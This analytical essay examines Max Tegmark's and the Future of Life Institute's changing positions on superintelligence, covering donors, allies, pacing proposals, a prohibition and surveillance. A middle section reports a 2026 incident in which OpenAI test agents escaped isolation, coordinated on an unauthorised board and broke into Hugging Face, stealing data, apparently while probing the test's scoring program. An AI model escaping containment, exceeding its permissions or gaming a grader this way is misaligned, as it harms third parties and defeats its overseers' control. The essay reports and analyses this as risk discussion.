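Critics have often attacked FLI over its donors. In *L’ipocrisia del rischio di estinzione denunciato dai boss dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2023), the Italian news site L’Indipendente complained that an association funded mostly by Elon Musk had called for a halt that would not have hurt his business plans. TIME also described Musk that year as an adviser to the institute. The complaint is partly fair, since he had no model close to GPT-4 in March 2023, so a pause would have cost him nothing, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

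Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l’AI* names Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as a major supporter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and places Elon Musk's support in the past. The list of donors that put Musk's foundation first for 2021 left out a cryptocurrency gift worth several hundred million dollars that Buterin made that year. FLI's company grades also show no sign that Musk bought any favours. His company xAI was the only American company to fail, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

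With a gift as large as Buterin's, FLI doesn't need money from AI companies, so Tegmark can criticise any of them. But FLI doesn't depend on small donors either, so the people who sign its letters can't do much if they dislike how it uses their names.

Key4biz also describes a split within AI safety between researchers and organisations that want to make AGI safe and others, including Tegmark, who would prefer that nobody built it. Some foundations and companies have become more cautious as the debate has grown more polarised. The split matters for FLI's strategy because many of the people best able to judge whether AGI can be controlled are in the first group.

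### Allies outside the technology industry

In September 2025 Tegmark and other experts drafted an "Appeal" on AI for Pope Leo XIV. In May 2026 the Pope published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. That autumn the Vatican invited some of the experts back for a closed seminar, which FLI organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. Luna (2026) interviewed Tegmark there for *L'intelligenza artificiale è fuori controllo*, an article in the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*.

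Tegmark told him that the Pope had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and had opposed giving AI legal personality, which Tegmark summed up as no rights for bots. Tegmark was pleased with the timing because the Pope was about to visit Argentina, where the government had proposed to legalise companies run by AI with no people in them. The Pope had also said that developers should build tools, not conscious beings or beings that deserve rights, which is close to Tegmark's case for "tool AI".

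This is Tegmark's account of the speech, and he had reason to stress the parts he liked. The encyclical supports his position less clearly. *Eli Pariser* (2026), an interview in the Italian Catholic daily Avvenire, quotes the encyclical's main thesis, that the first choice is whether to build Babel or rebuild Jerusalem, not whether to say yes or no to technology. A reader could take superintelligence for the tower of Babel, but the thesis falls well short of a call for prohibition.

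The Vatican does offer Tegmark a kind of moral leadership that no government can. In the same interview, according to Newsbomb's Greek summary, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*, he said people were hungry for moral leadership because most of the arguments they hear are about profit or giving one country more power. The Pope has no AI company and no side in the race between the United States and China, so neither government can easily dismiss him as a competitor.

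In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. FLI's *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, a podcast page from November 2026, lists two October episodes on similar subjects. In one, Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discusses how AI is changing human psychology, and in the other, Sherry Turkle discusses machines that seek people's attachment. In 2023 critics accused FLI of ignoring harms that were already happening. Companions are one such harm, and the subject gives FLI a Republican ally while a Republican president is reluctant to restrict AI.

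In February 2026, the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the limits it had placed on military use of its AI. Tegmark responded by asking lawmakers to write such limits into law. A limit that a company sets for itself lasts only as long as the company can resist a powerful customer. The Index's reviewers gave some support to this view, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

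FLI's advertising focuses on jobs. Tegmark backed "Replacement AI", a satirical campaign in San Francisco about companies that replace human workers with AI. On the American news programme Democracy Now!, he said that the biggest profits come from taking the money that went to workers and paying it to the owners of the machines. FLI's other recent projects include "Protect What's Human" and a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", so it now often asks people to stand up for humans without mentioning superintelligence.

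This message wins supporters more easily, but the advertising doesn't settle what they should ask for. Someone who fears for his job might be satisfied with a tax on automation or a guaranteed income, and neither would help prevent loss of control. Some of FLI's allies would reject a guaranteed income, as Steve Bannon's objection to workers living on handouts shows.

### The Hugging Face break-in

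In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, and several days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

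Tegmark explained the incident on television before METR's report came out. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he says an agent spent four and a half days on its task before deciding that the best way to complete it was to hack onto the open internet. From there it got into Hugging Face and three other organisations, took over computer clusters and stole data. He called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" because it did no enormous harm itself but showed what more capable systems might do.

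He also called the agent "an alien type of being that can have goals of its own", which goes further than the evidence. METR thought the attack was mostly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so the agents seem to have been pursuing a goal that came from the test, in ways OpenAI had not allowed. This fits Tegmark's 2017 warning about competence directed at the wrong goal better than it fits his new warning.

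The programme had just played a clip of President Trump saying that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark replied that whoever built superintelligence first would lose "and take the rest of the world with them". He told viewers to look at which species is in the cages at the zoo. He also defined AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a "well-educated human".

The interview took its title from his complaint that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches." He said that if New Yorkers wanted to worry about salmonella every time they ate out, they could get rid of the food inspectors. The comparison makes the lack of rules vivid, but it doesn't fit the break-in very well. Food inspectors look for known bacteria in kitchens that serve the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a rule that applied only when a company sold a product would not have stopped them. Tegmark's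 comparison with research on dangerous viruses fits better, because governments regulate the experiments themselves.

By October he was using the same incident to argue that superintelligence is a new species. In an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and pointed out that the agents had found one another, cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and quarrelled. He then asked listeners to imagine robots that wanted to cover California with data centres. If people tried to stop the robots from demolishing their homes, the robots might justify attacking them as self-defence.

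The agents' messages are alarming because they are good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without anyone planning it, but they are weak evidence for a new species. The agents depended on computers, electricity and staff that they did not control, and copying a program is much easier than building the factories that robots would need.

### "Already out of control"

At the end of October 2026, Tegmark went further in his interview with *Corriere della Sera*. According to Newsbomb, he said that loss of control of AI had already happened. This is not true on the usual definition of loss of control, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they were doing, and it later paused some of its training.

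He probably meant the competition among the companies, since he went on to describe it. Luna quotes him comparing it to a Greek tragedy. He said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all broken promises, and that Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis each think AI is so dangerous that they trust none of the other three with it. In his account, they are trapped by a curse that none of them can break, even if they understand it, so the rest of the world has to step in. Tegmark would hardly ask for that if he thought people had already lost the power to stop AI.

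The idea that company leaders are trapped dates back to at least September 2023, when Tegmark told the *Guardian* that many had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom". A member of an Italian mailing list, replying to the article *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*, found this story irritating, unless the executives wanted people to believe they had a pathological addiction.

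In 2023 Tegmark explained why companies don't stop by stressing what each would lose, but now he says their leaders distrust one another. Distrust is a stronger argument for inspectors and laws, because a shared promise does little to reassure leaders who expect the others to cheat.

When Luna asked whether the 2023 letter had failed, Tegmark called it a great success because it had made worry about AI respectable, much the same reason he gave in 2023. He recalled that everyone had already been saying in private that the course was dangerous. Dunn (2026) gives some support for this in *Chi specula sulla paura dell'ia*, an article from the *New Statesman*, which reports that British ministers and officials were already simulating AI disasters in the winter of 2022, including one in which chatbots helped someone make a nerve agent to release into the Thames.

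### Pacing and prohibition

By the time of that interview, several of the leaders he described as trapped were asking for slower development. In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees, including some from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international efforts to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, because society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only for the means to slow down, which Tegmark described on Democracy Now! as building "some brakes".

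Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised to match the commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to FLI's position. In November Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari had again called for a ban, after Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself.

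| Call | What it would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet, since it asks for the means to slow down | Not specified |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The general speed of development, by agreement | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The wider pause would end once federal safety rules existed |
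| FLI's 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |

Someone who wants pacing may still want superintelligence, only later and with better preparation. A company can therefore support pacing and still plan to build it eventually, which FLI's prohibition would not allow. But pacing could affect companies sooner, because it applies to the models they are training now, while FLI's prohibition would not affect them until they came close to superintelligence. The bill would both pace development and prohibit superintelligence.

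The two demands require many of the same tools. Enforcing a ban requires knowing who is training what, and the tools for slowing development would reveal that. Tegmark therefore has good reason to welcome the employees' letter, even though it doesn't ask for a prohibition. The risk for him is that politicians may treat an agreement on pace as a reason not to pass a ban.

Pacing also leaves a great deal up to the companies. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since a company near the front benefits if everyone slows down together. But he invited outsiders into his own company too, which he would have little reason to do if he were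 only trying to hold back his rivals.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein raised a more basic objection, saying there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the people who own the technology were the real threat. If she is right, both demands address the wrong threat, though a law that put inspectors into AI companies would still limit what their owners could do.

The companies have also shown that they can pause work for a while without a general agreement. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past the restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release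 in October.

These pauses count against the claim that no company can stop alone. But they were short, they followed the companies' own incidents, and each company decided for itself when to start again. A company that can stop for two weeks after an accident may still be unable to stop for two years as a precaution.

The US government has chosen a weaker measure than pacing or prohibition. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Even the single light requirement Tegmark had offered Ball as a starting point would have been binding.

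The White House has also issued an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Shapira's *Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* lists it among the sources for a debate. Common Dreams notes that Trump now uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. This makes FLI's task harder, because Americans who hear the word from the president may take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on the chatbots they already use.

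## How far his views changed, and his own explanation

By 2026 Tegmark wanted governments to ban superintelligence, which his 2017 book had invited readers to imagine living with. The four main documents from this period differ more in their demands than in the dangers they describe.

| | *Life 3.0* (2017) | The 2023 letter | *The Hopium Wars* (2024) | The 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What sort of future do you want? | Should we risk losing control of our civilization? | Should democracies race China to AGI? | Should anyone build superintelligence yet? |
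| When AGI is expected | Nobody knows; many researchers expect it this century | No date | Probably before anyone can control it | No date for AGI; companies aim for superintelligence within ten years |
| Main danger | A very capable AI with the wrong goals, or the wrong owners | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | Loss of control, whichever country wins | Loss of control, lost jobs, concentrated power |
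| Remedy | Safety research and a wide public conversation | A pause of at least six months | National safety standards that allow tool AI and hold back AGI | A prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Who should decide | Everyone | AI companies and outside experts, or governments if the companies refuse | National regulators | Scientists and the public |
| Audience | General readers | AI companies, then governments | People in national security, technology and AI safety | Governments and voters |

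Tegmark's proposed remedy changed most. Readers of *Life 3.0* could act on it themselves by thinking, talking and filling in a survey, but his later remedies need someone with the power to stop a company.

### What Tegmark says about the change

Tegmark has explained the change several times, usually in a sentence or two. His longest account is an interview with Wiblin and Harris, recorded in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. He said *Life 3.0* grew out of the career advice he gives students, whom he asks what future excites them. A student who can only list cancer, murder and being run over by a bus has a "terrible strategy for career planning", and he thought humanity was making the same mistake with its dystopian films. He gave the book a hopeful tone partly because he believed people steer better when they know where they want to go, so the tone is a poor measure of how worried he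 was.

In the same interview he said he had hoped that powerful AI would be harder to build, leaving more time for safety research, and that researchers would understand the systems they ended up with. Neither hope had come true. Google's language model PaLM could work out the capital of the state east of the one with "the faces on it", meaning Mount Rushmore. He said many researchers would have thought this impossible seven years earlier without a breakthrough in logic-based systems, but it had mostly taken more data and computing power.

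In September 2023 TIME asked Tegmark how the moment differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier, the year after the book came out. "Power has grown even faster than I expected," he answered, and regulation had progressed "even slower". The word "even" implies that he had already expected power to grow quickly and regulation to move slowly.

He gave a more personal reason in a reply under *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that an AGI race between militaries had been his worst nightmare since his teens, but that he hadn't expected "the good guys" who lead Anthropic to be "pouring gasoline on it". People's memories of what they feared as teenagers aren't very reliable, and Tegmark has probably misdated at least one event in his own story. His surprise about Anthropic is easier to believe, because in 2015 Dario Amodei was helping a funder review proposals for FLI's first safety grants.

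Shashi Tharoor, an Indian politician and author, wrote in a March 2026 column for The New Indian Express that *Life 3.0* treated AGI as a "distant, almost mythological horizon" and that language models then turned Tegmark from a visionary into a Cassandra. He adds that Tegmark publicly admits his forecasts were far too conservative, but quotes no such admission. Tegmark's answer to TIME comes close to one, though it concerns the power of AI and gives no date for AGI.

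Tharoor is right that Tegmark now sounds more urgent, but some of the details don't fit. Tegmark wrote in 2017 that Life 3.0 might arrive within the lifetimes of people already alive, so he did not treat it as mythological. Tharoor's example of the models that changed everything is GPT-5, released in 2025, but Tegmark was already calling the situation his worst case in 2022. The column also describes him as asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, which was his demand in 2023, and leaves out the 2025 Statement.

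### Shorter forecasts and no way to control AGI

The simplest explanation for the change is that the evidence became more worrying, and the timelines he relied on did get much shorter. In Pogue's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a 2015 *Scientific American* interview, he said the things people worried about might exist "in 20 years or 50 years or 100 years". In 2022 he told Wiblin and Harris that AGI, and "a fair bit beyond it", would most likely arrive within our lifetime. A year later he told TIME that many experts expected AI to outsmart humans at most tasks within a few years. By October 2024 he was citing a forecast that a weak form of AGI would arrive in 2027, along with several leading researchers who thought AGI likely in 5 to 15 years.

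Most of these are other people's forecasts, and he says the exact date doesn't matter. In *The Hopium Wars* he claims only that AGI will probably come before anyone knows how to align or control it. That comparison could lead a supporter of research to support a ban. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that learning to control AGI takes 30 years. If AGI is 50 years away, the right policy is to start the research now, since it will finish 20 years early. If AGI is 10 years away, the research will finish 20 years late. More money might save a few of those years, but only delaying AGI can gain the rest. Tegmark could have applied the same rule in 2015, when FLI paid for research, and in 2023, when it asked for a pause.

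The evidence on control changed less than the evidence on speed. Nobody knew how to control a superintelligence in 2017 either. Tegmark writes that the problem has proved harder than many researchers expected, and he can draw on his own group's experience since 2017. But seven years without a solution is only weak evidence that the problem is hard, because few people were working on it. His own work on formal proofs is slight evidence that it is easier.

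The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. By May 2022 Tegmark had seen most of what worried him. He and other researchers had been polling experts since 2015, and many developments were arriving sooner than predicted. Rob Wiblin told him that some forecasts of general AI on the website Metaculus had moved five to ten years closer in about a month. Tegmark agreed that the progress was striking, but he didn't call for a pause because he found it hard to imagine humanity agreeing to one. GPT-4 strengthened his case the following March, and by then ChatGPT had also given him an audience.

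### From colleagues to voters

Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that in January 2015 people would discuss AGI only "with trusted friends in a bar", because colleagues dismissed anyone who took it seriously as a crazy philosopher. FLI held its Puerto Rico conference to change that by introducing people who built AI to people who worried about it. He gave nearly the same reason for the 2023 letter, which he hoped would make the worry respectable among the public. In the transcript of Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he says the vagueness of the 2025 Statement was "not a bug, but a feature", since its purpose was moral leadership. He has spent a decade trying to show worried people that others share their worry, with a larger audience each time.

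Tegmark gave up the hope that companies would hold themselves back, and he had largely explained why in 2022. He said medical researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but it took decades to get much regulation because tobacco companies were rich enough to capture their regulators. He saw the same thing starting in AI. A public health conference would never let cigarette makers sponsor it, he said, but Google and Facebook had booths at the largest AI conference. He expected trouble whenever a regulator had less money or power than the company it regulated, and thought the first company to build AGI might be able to take over the government.

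This argument supports passing a law early, while governments are still stronger than the companies. It also counts against the "FDA for AI" that Tegmark wants, because a rich company could capture that agency too. In the debate with Ball, he asked for independent experts with no money at stake and argued that approval rules would change what companies want. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug makers spend far more on trials because they can't sell a drug without them. Approval rules would give AI companies a reason to do safety research, but wouldn't stop them from lobbying for an easier test.

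His strategy also changed more gradually than the headlines suggest. FLI was talking to lawmakers in California and Brussels years before the letter, and it kept inviting companies to cooperate in 2023. Strategy explains the timing of his demands, especially his move from private pessimism in 2022 to a public campaign ten months later, but not why he wanted a halt.

### What stayed the same

There is a good case that Tegmark's basic beliefs hardly changed. In September 2017 he told the radio programme Science Friday that humanity had to win a "race" between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in handling it (PRI, 2017). His answer to TIME six years later seems to describe the same race, with technology advancing faster than expected and regulation more slowly.

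He also still argues that learning from mistakes, as people did with cars and seat belts, would be too dangerous with superhuman AI. He used the car example in the 2017 interview and again with Ball eight years later, when he added that nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what went wrong.

His interest in whether people want superintelligence goes back to at least 2017, when FLI asked the question in a survey. Under the Statement's demand for strong public buy-in, a "no" would now stop the work. Close readers of *Life 3.0* could already see a warning in it. The host of the podcast *Ask A Biologist* introduced the book as both an exploration of AI and a cautionary tale.

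The same 2017 interview contains the best evidence against this view. "I don't think we should try to stop technology," he said. "I think it's impossible." PRI reported that he disagreed with people whose fear of AI made them want to put the brakes on the entire idea. He later called for a prohibition on building superintelligence, so his views changed in at least one respect.

Tegmark could answer that he still doesn't want to stop technology. He told Ball that he was tired of politicians who thought the only choice was between more AI and less. He sees "two paths", one towards controllable tools, which he wants companies to build as fast as they can, and one towards superintelligence. In 2017 he already supported a ban on one use of AI, autonomous weapons. His later position was new in treating superintelligence as another part of the technology that people could leave out. In *Life 3.0*,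 superintelligence is mostly the expected outcome unless something terrible or very unusual happens first. The later position is more hopeful, but it works only if people can tell a tool from an early superintelligence, and his critics have good reasons to doubt that they can.

He has also become more optimistic about stopping, although he now sounds more frightened. He thought it impossible in 2017 and hard to imagine in 2022. By 2025 he put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing, but was "quite optimistic" that they would act. One reason was that American security officials had started to hear about Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data centre and might add it to the list of countries they track as threats. Tharoor's comparison of him with Cassandra, whose warnings nobody believed, doesn't quite work because Tegmark expects governments to believe him.

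### Would a prohibition need the surveillance state of *Life 3.0*?

In the scenario that *Life 3.0* calls 1984, people use a surveillance state to ban the research that could lead to superintelligence. Tegmark has since predicted, in *The Hopium Wars*, that racing to AGI will lead to an "eternal 1984", with "a non-human Big Brother". When Shapira defined doom as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count too. He still regards total surveillance as a disaster, then, but he now expects it from building superintelligence rather than from preventing it.

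This change is reasonable if a prohibition needs only modest monitoring, and one of his own examples suggests how that could work. He told Ball that he isn't allowed to start new plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, even if he promises to be careful. The government enforces that rule by controlling the plutonium, so it doesn't need to watch every physicist at home. A large training run also needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Inspecting a few dozen data centres is much closer to nuclear inspection than to Orwellian surveillance.

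That answer depends on superintelligence staying expensive to build. Tegmark conceded in 2023 that more efficient models would undermine it. A year earlier he had complained that large models were already so easy to build that "everyone and their uncle" was making one. If the number of chips needed keeps falling, inspectors will have to move from data centres to offices and eventually to homes, and the monitoring will look more like the scenario in the book. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute addresses this by limiting research as well as chips, which would require monitoring researchers.

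Tegmark hasn't dealt with the problem of secret projects in either of the places where he argues his case most fully. His preferred model, approval before sale, would cover companies that want customers, but not an army or the Omegas, who never sold their AI. In the essay he expects the United States and China to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" so that companies can't escape to countries with weak or corrupt governments, but he doesn't say what their inspectors could look at or who would inspect the two of them. When Ball told him that a licensing system might end with a small group controlling both the technology and everyone else, Tegmark answered with safety standards and never explained how a government would find a secret project.

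He mentioned surveillance once in that debate, as a reassurance, saying he was confident that China's government watches DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies much more closely than the American government watches its own. He may well be right, and that may make a Chinese halt more likely. But a halt that relies on the Chinese state's existing powers doesn't show that a democracy could enforce one without acquiring similar powers.

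His best remaining defence is that the monitoring would be temporary. He told Ball that safe superintelligence in 20 years would be much better than superintelligence in three, and a 20-year ban isn't a permanent 1984. However, the Statement has no end date, and better hardware would make the inspections more intrusive each year the ban lasted.

### Worthy descendants

In one of the twelve futures in *Life 3.0*, AIs replace humanity while the last humans look on like proud parents. FLI's survey let readers choose it as their ideal society. In 2024 Tegmark called the view that smarter machines should succeed us "an anti-human agenda", which looks like a reversal.

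He never endorsed the idea, though. In the book he doubted that anyone could know whether the affectionate robot children were pretending. He repeated the doubt in his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He said that some people are fine with AI taking over as long as the machines are worthy descendants, but asked how we would know that they had adopted our best values and weren't tricking us into seeing them as human. He also thought that people who don't want human extinction should have a say. In *The Hopium Wars* he again insists that all of humanity should have one. His reasons there are much the same, but he is harsher about the people who disagree.

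Tegmark's descriptions of machines are in tension with one another. In 2017 he defined life as anything that processes information, keeps its complexity and copies itself, whatever it is made of. He told PRI that Life 3.0 could become "the master of its own destiny". As late as 2022 he said that superintelligence might be "the next stage in the development of life in our universe" and called this a very inspiring idea. In 2024 he criticised people who saw smarter machines as the worthy next stage of human evolution. By 2025 he was calling such machines aliens and was concerned with humanity's destiny instead.

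The two statements can be reconciled. In 2022 he wanted people to put the new intelligence to "awesome uses", which assumes that people are still there to use it, while the thinkers he criticised in 2024 were content for people to disappear. But his definition of life rules out the easiest argument against replacement, that machines aren't really alive or can't really matter, so he can't prefer humans just because they are made of carbon.

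That leaves him with two arguments, lack of consent and doubt about the machines' values. The first is strong today because hardly anyone has agreed to be replaced. It would be weaker if the public agreed, as the Statement allows in principle for superintelligence. Even then, a majority that wanted successors would be choosing extinction for the minority that didn't, and no arrangement could satisfy both groups. The doubt about values is harder to remove, because an untrustworthy machine seeking trust would give the same answers as a trustworthy one.

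His cosmic outlook also explains why the prohibition is conditional. In the 2018 talk he said that sticking with low technology was suicide, because an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually kill a species that never developed anything better. Five years later he used the same word for the race to AGI. The two warnings are compatible if the delay is short, since waiting 20 years adds little to the risk from asteroids. They are also compatible with a permanent ban, but only if tool AI proves good enough to deflect an asteroid.
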